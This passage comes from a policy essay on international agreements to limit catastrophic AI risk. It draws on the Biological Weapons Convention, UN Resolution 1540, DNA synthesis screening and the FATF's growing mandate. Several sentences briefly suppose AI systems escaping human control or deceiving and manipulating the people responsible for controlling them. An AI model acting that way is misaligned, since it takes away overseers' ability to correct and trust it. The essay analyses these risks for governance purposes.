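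The government published no plan. Members of the convention met in Geneva from 8 December in a working group they had created in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. American diplomats briefed some delegations beforehand but submitted no working paper on the proposal. On 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime side event. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions for discussion, starting with what AI is.

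DiNanno suggested that AI could:

- improve the members' annual reports and help governments to fill them in;
- flag research that might be a cause for concern;
- help states to monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and trace the source of an attack;
- improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Several of these would be useful, and some might turn up signs of a violation. But they mostly help a government to watch its own territory, whereas verification means checking other governments. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, published in The Trench by Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reports that DiNanno said halfway through his speech that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures". When he returned to verification in his last paragraph, he called for new thinking and did not mention AI. Officials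 from the departments of War, Health and Energy then described other uses of AI, such as drug development. When a representative of an NGO asked how anyone could ensure that AI verification worked, the speakers avoided the question.

The side event took place alongside the annual meeting of states parties, which achieved even less. The meeting was due to last three days but closed on the first, after Russia repeated its objections to how observers take part. A 20-minute break for consultations lasted 90 minutes and did not solve the problem. About a dozen delegations spoke afterwards, and none explicitly supported Russia. The working group had also run out of time the week before, after reaching page 21 of a 29-page draft.

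Zanders concludes that Trump had no concrete system in mind. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and Trump improvised freely on other subjects but not on verification. Zanders also reports a rumour in Geneva that the health secretary, Robert Kennedy Jr., had pressed for the passage late in the drafting.

Fluegel, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, was more hopeful. In an article published eleven days before the side event, he agreed that AI would not solve verification, but he cared more about the political signal. For more than two decades the United States had answered calls for verification with vague statements, and now its president had raised the subject himself. Fluegel advised other members to offer the administration things it would like, such as a role for American AI tools in helping poorer countries with biomedical science and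 treaty reports. He also warned that the opportunity would be lost unless someone acted on it.

Both men could be right about the speech, since a vague remark can still give diplomats something to work with. Their disagreement depends on whether the United States followed it up. DiNanno's visit was some follow-up, because Zanders could recall only three earlier appearances by American officials of that rank or higher. But it produced no proposal for other governments to answer.

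Even a detailed proposal would have faced the old problem of inspection. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that an AI system could improve how members collect and compare information, but could not create a verification regime that they have not agreed to. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories make weapons, and that a very good system flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 100 of its 109 alarms would be false. Someone would have to visit all 109 laboratories to find the nine that make weapons, and the convention has no inspectors.

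Members would also have to trust the system itself. Guthrie asks whether it would learn from classified information, which might leak, and whether governments would trust its conclusions if they could not follow its reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence a Double-Edged Sword*, DiEuliis adds that states could manipulate such tools to hide activity or distort data.

### The talks in 2026

The working group met again in February and August 2026. Guthrie's reports on those sessions do not mention Trump's system. They record that in February the United States proposed that a future group on verification should concentrate on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. Many delegations wanted a wider remit. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the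 BWC Working Group* (2026).

A year after the speech, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological weapons. At home, however, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration was reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts, amid fears that AI could enable biological attacks.

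The wider talks made more progress. By late August members had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, including text from informal meetings. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. A final agreement would set up two advisory and assistance bodies and a group to discuss verification, but the convention would still have no inspectors. According to Guthrie, participants in the talks said in December 2025 that a permanent organisation would be at least a decade away even if negotiations began at once.

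Some of the hardest remaining disputes are over Article X and have little to do with the ban. Under that article, members promise to share biological materials and knowledge for peaceful use. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries want to keep control of those decisions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the exporters' position as a defence of sovereign authority. Iran and Russia have raised most of the recent objections to the draft, and Guthrie reports that some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of Article X. The convention has therefore always been somewhat broader than its ban, and the promise to share now gives members more to disagree about.

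### What American support proves

Supporters of catastrophe-only agreements could take some encouragement from this record. A president who distrusts the UN chose a mass-casualty weapon as a subject for cooperation, and his diplomats asked to keep verification close to the core ban. A sovereignty-minded government would behave roughly this way if the argument for narrow scope is correct.

But the United States has belonged to the convention since 1975, so in his speech Trump offered to enforce an existing rule and accepted no new duty. His proposal would use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons and would not restrict AI itself. A government can support that and still oppose every international limit on its AI companies.

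The record therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that such a government will keep and even champion a narrow rule that is already in force and has no inspectorate. Stronger evidence would be its acceptance of a new obligation that significantly limits its sovereignty, such as opening American biodefence laboratories to foreign inspectors or letting an outside body test American AI models for dangerous biological knowledge. The questions about "legally-binding" measures in August 2026 suggest reluctance to accept such an obligation, but they don't settle the matter, because members have had no detailed inspection plan to accept or refuse since 2001, and the United States has gone along with the plan for a group on verification.

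Lewis, a sceptic about any agreement on AI and biological weapons, sees little interest in formal treaties of any kind. He argues that agreements depend first on a shared fear, like the one after the Cuban missile crisis, and that each additional participant makes them harder to reach. If he is right, narrow scope can do little to produce an agreement until the major powers are equally worried.

### What 189 promises are worth

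Guthrie credits the convention with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading widely. The ban constrains even governments that cheat, because they have to hide their laboratories and cannot openly threaten an enemy with weapons they deny having. Members must also pass the ban into national law, which gives the police grounds to act against private actors. However, many states might have avoided biological weapons anyway, for the same military reasons as Nixon, so nobody can say how much of the restraint the treaty caused.

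Membership of the convention is a poor guide to compliance. North Korea and Iran are both members, but in a report the American government accuses North Korea of running an offensive programme that includes genetically engineered agents, and judges that Iran has not abandoned its intention to do research for offensive purposes, according to The Washington Times (2025). Other members cannot send inspectors to check either judgement, so they have to rely on American intelligence or their own, and most lack the means to run intelligence services on that scale.

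How much the lack of verification matters for AI depends on the damage one violator could do. A state that secretly makes germ weapons endangers others, but they can still prepare vaccines and threaten retaliation, and they give up little by not making such weapons themselves. A state that secretly trained an AI system beyond anyone's control could defeat the agreement's purpose even if every other state complied. States that slowed their own AI work would also risk falling behind one that cheated. For a limit on frontier AI, a smaller agreement that could check the few states able to break it might be more useful than an unverified one among 189 states.

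## Security Council Resolution 1540: rules against non-state misuse, and why loss-of-control limits cost states more

The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, which must then extend the ban to private actors through national law. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 imposed a similar duty on every state, including those outside the convention, and covered nuclear and chemical weapons as well. The resolution is the nearest existing model for international rules against non-state misuse of AI, meaning its use by criminals, terrorists or other private actors to cause harm.

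US President George W. Bush called for the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003. An American draft then circulated for months among the Council's five permanent members before anyone else saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) describes how a plan aimed mainly at countering proliferation became a more focused code of conduct that all five could accept.

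Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004), every state must:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid private actors to make, acquire, move or use such weapons, or to finance an attempt;
- keep account of dangerous materials, guard them, police its borders and control exports.

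The resolution defines a non-state actor as anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". It therefore does not cover a government scientist who works on the state's own bomb. It also leaves states' rights and duties under existing weapons treaties unchanged.

The second duty applies however the weapon is designed, so states must already outlaw a terrorist's use of AI to make a pathogen. The third duty covers only materials, equipment and technology that appear in a relevant treaty, an arrangement between states or a national control list. An AI model that can help design a virus is not covered unless one of these includes it, so a new AI rule could fill that gap.

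### Legislating for the world

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members when it finds a threat to peace. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that this was quicker than making a treaty, and that the text does not authorise the use of force. All 15 Council members voted for the resolution on 28 April 2004, seven months after Bush's speech.

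Several states disliked the method. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004). He argued that its 15 members do not represent all UN member states, and that the five permanent members could veto any attempt to make them disarm. Brazil saw no need to put the entire text under the Charter's enforcement provisions. Spain's ambassador agreed that the Council was legislating for everyone, but he did not find the resolution intrusive, because each state could write the duties into its own law as it wished.

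Akram voted in favour after the sponsors revised the draft three times. The final text put no pressure on Pakistan to join treaties it had rejected, and the word "henceforth" made clear that the resolution did not apply to past conduct. Pakistan had reason to care about the second point because its best-known nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had admitted on television that February to passing nuclear technology abroad. Akram added that Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear sites, "much less inspections", and the resolution made no such demand.

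This vote is only weak evidence about whether narrow scope attracts members. Governments as different as those of the United States, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported the rules, but the resolution also bound the other 176 UN members of the time, which had no vote. Nobody knows how many of them would have signed a treaty with the same content.

### The record since 2004

The Council asked every state for a first report within six months. By November 2025, 185 states had reported and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The United Nations counts 539 reports in total, or about three for each reporting state in two decades. Only 39 states have sent the committee a voluntary plan for carrying out their duties.

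The reports mostly describe laws, and the committee cannot inspect anything. Its experts visited four states in the year to November 2025, all by invitation. BWC ISU (2022), from the biological convention's support unit, cited figures showing that, worldwide, the committee had recorded only 61% of the possible measures for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and 50% for biological weapons, which feature most in proposals on AI misuse.

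Much of the shortfall seems to come from a lack of money and staff. In March 2026, Council members pointed to uneven capacities and limited technical help, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). Only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had national export control laws. The committee also had vacancies in its group of experts. It had no chair for 2026 at the time, so the United States briefed the Council instead. At an August 2025 meeting, according to a United Nations summary, South Korea raised the concern that the template for assessing states, last revised in 2017, might not keep up with new technology.

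The resolution has kept to its original subject, but its committee has lasted much longer than planned. The Council created the committee for no more than two years, a limit that Pakistan welcomed, but has since extended its mandate to November 2032.

### Why these rules are cheap for governments

Resolution 1540 does not seem to rank especially low on Abbott and Snidal's scale of sovereignty costs, because it requires states to change their laws whether or not they consented. But its rules took little away from them.

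A government has its own reasons to keep nerve gas away from terrorists on its territory, since it would probably be among their first targets. New criminal offences and export licences also add to its powers at home, and no outside body decides how it uses them. Above all, the resolution does not restrict a government's own weapons programmes. In the speech explaining his vote, Akram said that Pakistan would go on developing nuclear weapons and missiles.

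Because of these features, governments give up little by following the rules, but the rules can still harm the people they govern. For example, an authoritarian state can use a broad law against terrorism to jail its critics. The concept of sovereignty cost leaves out this harm because it covers only what the state gives up. For poor states, the main burden is administrative. The resolution invites richer states to help, and 46 have offered, but the committee received only five new requests for help in 2025.

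### DNA screening and the letter of June 2026

Screening DNA orders is the most developed example of a misuse rule connected with AI. Scientists have known for more than twenty years how to rebuild some viruses from pieces of DNA, which companies sell online. To screen an order, a company compares it with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is legitimate. Many large suppliers already do both voluntarily.

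On 3 June 2026, an open letter called on American lawmakers to require suppliers to screen nucleic acid synthesis orders and keep records of them, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening misses. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) names two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), as the letter's main organisers. The signatories listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, executives of DNA companies, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

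Semafor reported that the three AI chiefs wanted laws to prevent the use of AI to create bioweapons, but the law their letter asked for would regulate companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it, and place no duty on AI developers. The signatories call the evidence about present dangers from AI "genuinely mixed" and argue that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. The letter is therefore good evidence of agreement on a narrow biosecurity measure, but it does not show that AI companies would accept an equally strict rule on their own products.

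The White House introduced a partial requirement for DNA screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. Desktop synthesis machines may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers.

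Bills in both houses of Congress would close that gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to set screening rules within a year for every company that sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States. It would also help suppliers detect buyers who split a dangerous order among several companies. Auditors would send test orders at random, and a company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $750,000. As with Resolution 1540, the government would gain powers over private companies without admitting foreign inspectors.

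Such a law would reach beyond the United States because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell there. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without multilateral diplomacy, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. If that works, this part of a catastrophe-only agreement may be partly unnecessary. It would still be useful against suppliers with no American customers, because buyers turned away elsewhere would go to them next.

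CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that list-based screening will probably miss AI-designed agents over time, since a new sequence may not resemble anything on the list. An international rule that prescribed today's lists could soon be out of date, so it would be better to require screening that passes regular tests.

### Misuse rules for AI developers

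The controls in Resolution 1540 have fairly close equivalents for AI models. States must guard dangerous materials, and they could require companies to guard a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. States must also check who will use sensitive exports, and AI companies could check customers who want help with advanced virology. Companies could report attempted misuse to the police, as the new American policy requires for suspicious DNA orders.

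Like DNA screening, security and customer checks require a government to give up little. It gives up more when reports go abroad, because its intelligence service might prefer to keep a software flaw secret and exploit it. Xinhua reported that at the Security Council in September 2026, Altman asked for secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly found vulnerabilities, and Yoshua Bengio asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents. A treaty could reduce what governments give up by requiring reports only to national authorities, but other countries would then learn of some dangers too late.

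A more serious objection is that misuse rules favour states whose companies keep their models closed. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can check customers, watch for misuse and cut people off. The developer of an open model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so it cannot check who uses the model or withdraw it. If the rules required customer checks and secure weights for all capable models, they would in effect ban open release. States with leading closed models would give up little, while states whose companies publish their models, or whose researchers depend on free ones, would lose a great deal.

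Developing countries already worry about this kind of outcome. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that in the Security Council's AI debate of September 2025, they repeatedly raised the fear of being left behind. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540, China also insisted that developing countries keep their right to dual-use technology for peaceful purposes.

The objection does not show that the rules are wrong. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for instance by helping them make biological weapons. If they are right, a restriction could be justified even if it burdens some states far more than others. Negotiators could apply it only to models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, and offer the states that lose most supervised access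 to closed models. DNA screening mostly avoids the problem, because a supplier checks the order whether an open model, a closed model or a human designed the sequence. That may be why the head of policy at EleutherAI, a research group known for open models, also supported the June letter.

### Limits that bind the state itself

Rules against non-state misuse can exempt the government because they rely on it to stop private wrongdoers. But an army or an intelligence service could lose control of an AI system as easily as a company could, and secrecy might leave fewer outsiders to notice the warning signs.

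Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare several possible futures, including one in which the US government runs a national project to build advanced AI quickly and control its development worldwide. They rate the risk of loss of control in this future as high but the risk of misuse as low, because a central project can impose safeguards and limit the spread of its models. The ratings are their own judgements, and their institute favours a halt to frontier AI. Still, the example shows how a government could comply with every misuse rule and run a very dangerous project. A treaty that copied Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor would exempt that project, so a limit meant to prevent loss of control has to cover state laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services.

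Other states' behaviour also matters more for loss-of-control limits than for misuse rules. Suppose that two states, A and B, can each follow a rule or ignore it. Each state that follows it makes both states safer, which is worth 2 to each. A state loses 1 by following a misuse rule, mostly in administration, and 3 by following a limit on frontier AI, because it gives up military and economic advantages. The table shows each state's total.

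| What the states do | Misuse rule (cost 1) | Loss-of-control limit (cost 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | A +3, B +3 | A +1, B +1 |
| A complies, B does not | A +1, B +2 | A −1, B +2 |
| Neither complies | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

State A does better by following the misuse rule whatever State B does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. Under the loss-of-control limit, A does better by cheating in both cases, even though both states prefer joint compliance to joint cheating. Neither state will keep to the limit for long unless it can see that the other is complying and can respond if the other stops.

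The result depends on the numbers, which represent what governments believe. A state that exports DNA and fears no attack at home might value its own screening at less than 1, and would then neglect a misuse rule too. A government that valued its own restraint on frontier AI at 4 would stop without proof that its rivals were doing the same. A government would also stop if it expected to lose very little by doing so, as Nixon did when he gave up germ weapons. At present, most governments that can build frontier AI probably expect to lose a great deal by stopping.

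Proof would have to come from the places that states protect most carefully, such as military data centres and unreleased models. A nuclear power might respond as Akram did in 2004, when he refused to allow inspections. Better security against thieves could also make proof harder to get. Barnett and Scher describe a future in which states hold back because each can threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects. That future largely requires security strong enough to keep out non-state actors but weak enough for rival governments to see one another's progress. If a misuse rule led to security that also kept rival governments out, states would lose some of what they now learn by spying and would need agreed inspections to replace it.

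| | Rules against non-state misuse | Limits against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they bind | Companies, laboratories and customers within each state | The same, plus the state's own laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services |
| What states must disclose | Their laws, and perhaps some reports of incidents | Large data centres, training runs and perhaps tests of unreleased models |
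| Who gains | Most states, including a state that acts alone | All states if the rivals comply, although the leader gives up most |
| What cheating yields | Lower costs and some extra trade, with more danger at home | A possible military and economic lead, with more danger for everyone |

### One agreement or two

A catastrophe-only agreement would normally contain both kinds of rule, and there are practical reasons to keep them together. A group that stole a frontier model could misuse it or lose control of it, so securing model weights reduces both dangers. The same inspectors could check both a company's security and the size of its training runs.

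Supporters might also hope to win acceptance for the unpopular loss-of-control limits by tying them to the popular misuse rules. This gives them little leverage if the misuse rules are as easy for states to accept as they seem. A state that benefits from screening DNA orders even when others don't would hurt itself by stopping to punish a rival that broke the training limit. Governments that reject inspections would also stay out of the whole agreement, so their DNA suppliers and computing companies would escape the misuse rules too.

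This favours taking misuse rules first, as Amodei's plan does with its ban on AI-made biological weapons. The United States and China have both spoken of preventing misuse, and the 2004 resolution took only months. But its later history gives little reason to expect the harder limits to follow. In 2004 Pakistan hoped that treaties would soon take over the Council's exceptional role, and Algeria wanted a binding agreement on all three kinds of weapon. A convention on nuclear terrorism followed in 2005, but governments have never agreed on one that covers all three. Algeria and Chile also wanted more about disarmament in the text, but Spain's ambassador thought too many references to it could have diluted the resolution. He said the resolution would not make states with such weapons disarm any faster.

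Separate agreements would let states adopt the less burdensome misuse rules without waiting for loss-of-control limits. The few states able to build frontier AI could begin talks on loss of control at the same time, since those talks don't depend on finishing the misuse rules. If the misuse rules had to come first, the companies and governments concerned could cite progress on terrorism as a reason to postpone limits on themselves.

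The two agreements might also need to be made by different bodies. The Security Council could impose misuse rules on all 193 UN members, as it did in 2004, although the Stimson Center reports that states disagree about whether it should have any role in AI governance. It could not impose training limits on the United States or China against their will, because both have a veto.

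## The Financial Action Task Force: how a narrow mandate grew

Resolution 1540 has kept to its original subject for more than twenty years, but the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's standards against money laundering, has taken on new ones. It began in 1989 as a temporary group concerned with drug money. It now also deals with terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cryptocurrency and online fraud, and its mandate has no end date. A government that fears mission creep (the growth of an institution's work beyond its original mandate) could cite FATF as a reason to distrust any promise that an AI agreement will stay narrow.

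### From drug money to digital currencies

The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. Drug traffickers were moving their profits through ordinary banks, and investigators lost track of the money once it crossed a border. FATF started with 16 members, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), a history of its first 30 years. Within about a year, the members agreed on 40 recommendations for detecting and punishing money laundering. Supporters of narrow scope would expect them to agree this quickly, but it also helped that all 16 were rich and on good terms.

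| Date | What FATF took on | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Laundering of drug money | The cocaine and heroin trade |
| 1996 | Proceeds of all serious crimes | No single event |
| 2001 | Terrorist financing | The attacks of 11 September |
| 2012 | Financing of weapons of mass destruction | The weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea |
| 2012 | Proceeds of corruption, now named in the mandate | Pressure from the G20, a group of major economies |
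| 2018 | Virtual assets such as bitcoin | Growing criminal use, and concern in the G20 |
| 2026 | A special focus on fraud, including scam centres | A worldwide rise in fraud |

*FATF*, a page by Belgium's financial intelligence unit (CTIF-CFI), describes the 1996 change. The OECD's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019) describes the G20's part in the rules on virtual assets, and the *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026) sets out the new focus on fraud.

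The addition of corruption is the closest parallel to what a government might fear from an AI agreement limited to catastrophic risks, which is that it would later expand to the divisive subjects it had left out, such as ethics and content. When members had previously renewed the mandate, they considered the word "corruption" too politically sensitive to include, according to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *Financial Action Task Force needs to focus on banks* (2012). They added it a few years later.

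### How the lists reach states that never joined

FATF has no treaty. Under FATF's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019), membership creates no legal rights or obligations. In 2019 it had only 38 members, but 205 jurisdictions had committed to its recommendations, most of them through nine regional bodies. It puts pressure on governments, including those outside its membership, by publishing lists of countries with weak controls:

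1. Assessors from other countries examine a country's laws and how well they work.
2. FATF opens a special review if the results are poor, for instance if the country falls well short on 20 of the 40 recommendations. It can also do so if the country refuses an evaluation or if a FATF member nominates it as a risk.
3. FATF seeks a commitment to reform from the government and sets a timetable.
4. It publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and a "black list" of those against which it asks other states to take precautions.
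5. Banks elsewhere examine their dealings with a listed country more closely, or end them.

On 30 October 2026 the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Burma. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that a US Treasury bureau told American banks to consider the lists when reviewing their own policies. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that such lists work through markets, because banks and investors may restrict a listed country's access to capital, which gives its government a reason to change its laws.

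By February 2019 FATF had publicly named 69 countries and removed 44 of them after reforms. Israel and Russia were on the first list, in 2000, and later became members. In 2015 FATF examined the terrorist financing laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions, and 96 countries then passed new legislation. These are FATF's own counts, and some of those countries might have legislated anyway. The new laws also did not always work. In FATF's evaluations, 44% of assessed countries had low effectiveness in preventing criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts, and none had high effectiveness.

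FATF's standards are soft law in Abbott and Snidal's terms, so they should have a low sovereignty cost. But a listed government has to create criminal offences, supervise its banks and set up an agency to receive reports of suspicious payments, or accept the consequences of staying on the list. Some of the standards have also become binding. In March 2019 the UN Security Council required all states to follow an existing FATF standard by making terrorist financing a crime even where the money has no link to a specific attack.

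### What listing does to capital flows

The size of the financial penalty is disputed. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. Their data are densest from 2005 to 2022. They compared each country's capital flows around the time of listing with an estimate of what those flows would have been without the listing, controlling for economic conditions selected by an algorithm. They also looked for a sudden change in flows in the quarter when FATF published its decision.

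With the first method, inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $10 billion a quarter would lose $130 million to $260 million in inflows. The second method showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the time of listing. Outflows changed less, and less consistently. When a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost flows returned, probably because foreign banks find it expensive to rebuild relationships they have ended.

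An earlier study for the International Monetary Fund, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), found a much larger effect. It examined 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was gray-listed. It also reviews older studies. Some found little or no effect, but one, based on records of payments between banks, found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad.

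The estimates differ partly because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and those countries might lose investors anyway. Banks may also react during the long evaluation, before the official decision. The 2026 study handles both problems more carefully, so its smaller estimates are probably more reliable.

Even a reliable figure would not show that governments change their laws because they fear losing capital. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether market pressure explains FATF's influence. If they are right, embarrassment or pressure from powerful governments may matter more. Either way, many states outside FATF have adopted rules they had no vote on.

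### Why the mandate grew

Vague terms made it easy for FATF's mandate to grow. FATF's *Ministers renew the mandate of the Financial Action Task Force until 2020* refers to "new and emerging threats to the integrity of the financial system", and almost any profitable crime could fit that description. The 2019 mandate also lets FATF take on new tasks whenever its members agree.

Each new threat was also similar to the previous one. A bank that already checks its customers and reports suspicious payments can look for terrorists' money with the same staff and software. FATF made this argument in 2019 when it called for stronger rules on proliferation financing, saying that these rules relied on the same range of measures. Each step therefore seemed small and cheap, but together they expanded FATF's mandate from cocaine profits to the financing of North Korea's weapons programme.

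The secretariat grew from three full-time staff at the start to 50 by 2019 and, according to CNAS (2022), 65 a few years later. FATF studies how criminals move money, and these studies tend to find gaps that new rules could fill. It examined virtual currencies in 2014 and then issued guidance. It made binding changes to its standards in 2018, and in June 2026 members approved a seventh update on how countries were applying them, according to FATF (2026). There is less evidence that the staff sought new work, since experts from member governments do much of the research and the members approve every standard.

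Powerful members had the most influence. Marshall Billingslea, the American official who led FATF in 2018–19, listed the open-ended mandate, the rules on virtual assets and progress on proliferation financing among its advances under the US presidency. Members can also use FATF against rivals. At a FATF meeting in October 2026, India raised Pakistan's failure to act against the militant leader Masood Azhar, according to Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026). FATF's president said that Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing.

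FATF's members decide by consensus, so none of these extensions went ahead over a member's formal objection. The governments with the most reason to complain were non-members, which had no part in the decisions.

### Regimes that grew less, or only by fresh consent

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, focused on nuclear material that the state declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited.

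The agency took some steps under its existing agreements, such as testing surfaces at declared sites for traces of enriched uranium, but it needed new consent for wider powers. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and requires states to report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It binds only the states that accept it. More than 140 have, but Brazil and Egypt have long declined, and Iran applied it for a time and then stopped. Inspectors gained more authority, but their job was still to look for the diversion of nuclear technology to weapons.

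The table compares FATF and nuclear safeguards with the three regimes from earlier cases.

| Regime | Did its subjects grow? | Who could block growth? | Did its strongest members want growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Yes, repeatedly | Any member, but no outsider | Yes |
| Nuclear safeguards | No, but inspectors gained powers | Each state, for itself | Yes, after 1991 |
| Resolution 1540 | No | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Little sign of it |
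| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Any member, because talks need consensus | Divided |
| Partial Test Ban | No | Any of the three original parties | No, the United States opposed it |

Broad wording does not seem to cause mission creep by itself. The ban on biological weapons is worded broadly enough to cover every new germ, yet it has not spread to other subjects. A veto does not prevent creep either if everyone who holds one wants the institution to grow. FATF stands out because its strongest members wanted growth and much of the burden fell on states without a vote. Five cases are too few to prove which of these factors mattered most, but together the factors explain FATF's growth better than the ambitions of its small staff do.

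### How a rule on catastrophic AI could spread

Suppose a treaty requires members to stop AI systems from helping with cyberattacks that could kill many people, for example by shutting down a power grid in winter. Developers would have to watch for users who want help breaking into computer networks. But a request to find a flaw in common software looks much the same whether the user wants to disable a hospital, steal card numbers or repair the flaw. The monitoring would therefore cover ordinary hacking from the start, even if developers had to report only the most serious cases.

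A gang might then lock a hospital's computers for ransom, and patients might die. Ministers would ask why a system that can detect such gangs reports only threats to power grids, and they would add ransomware. Online fraud would come next, because the same criminals commit it and the same reports would help catch them. FATF has already moved in this direction. It published studies of ransomware payments in March 2023 and cyber-enabled fraud that November, and its ministers made fraud a priority in 2026. In some countries, reporting could eventually extend to political speech, since governments can write cybercrime laws that also punish online criticism.

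Each of these steps might be a good idea, since ransomware does great harm and a government could reasonably want help against it. But a state that joined to prevent mass deaths would end up in a general system for policing the internet. Negotiators could slow this expansion by restricting what members may do with the reports. A narrow definition of the banned attack would help less, because developers would still have to collect information on ordinary hacking to find the catastrophic cases.

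A rule on mass manipulation would expand faster. Negotiators might intend to stop AI systems from inciting mass killing or persuading people to give up control of those systems. But persuasion works through messages, so someone would have to judge which ones are manipulative. Before an election, a government could claim that foreign deepfakes threatened the state's survival and ask for their removal. The treaty would then be regulating content. It would be safer to leave manipulation out, or to cover only AI systems that deceive the people responsible for controlling them.

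States could also enforce an AI agreement by listing countries with poor ratings. Companies that sell chips or rent out computing power could then refuse customers in those countries, as banks do under the Task Force's lists. A government that never signed would have to adopt the rules or lose access to computing power. Such pressure might be justified if one careless country could endanger everyone, but it would undermine the claim that a narrow agreement leaves outsiders free to choose.

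FATF might even make AI rules itself. Its *Horizon Scan*, a study of AI and deepfakes, is part of what it calls a staged approach to emerging technologies. FATF's work on virtual assets began with a similar study.

### Drafting against drift

When a government decides whether to join an agreement, it considers what the agreement may become as well as what it is now. In the example of the three states, R gains 1 from the catastrophe clause, but its total falls to −1 if the ethics clause is added. If R thinks there is a 60% chance of that addition, the agreement is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 to R, so it stays out of an agreement it would otherwise have joined. Drafting that keeps an agreement's scope from growing can therefore win members, but every way of doing this has drawbacks when the technology changes quickly.

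The treaty could use a closed list, naming the harms it covers, such as AI-made biological weapons, and excluding everything else. This would clearly protect against vague terms like "emerging threats", but a danger that nobody foresaw would remain outside the treaty until members agreed to add it. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution. Its general ban stays fixed, while members can update its lists of declared chemicals by a simpler procedure. In 2019, about 20 months after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, they added the family of chemicals used there. An AI treaty could likewise fix its list of harms and let members update the technical tests. Changes to the tests would still need scrutiny, because lowering a limit on training compute could bring thousands of ordinary companies under the treaty without adding any harm to the list.

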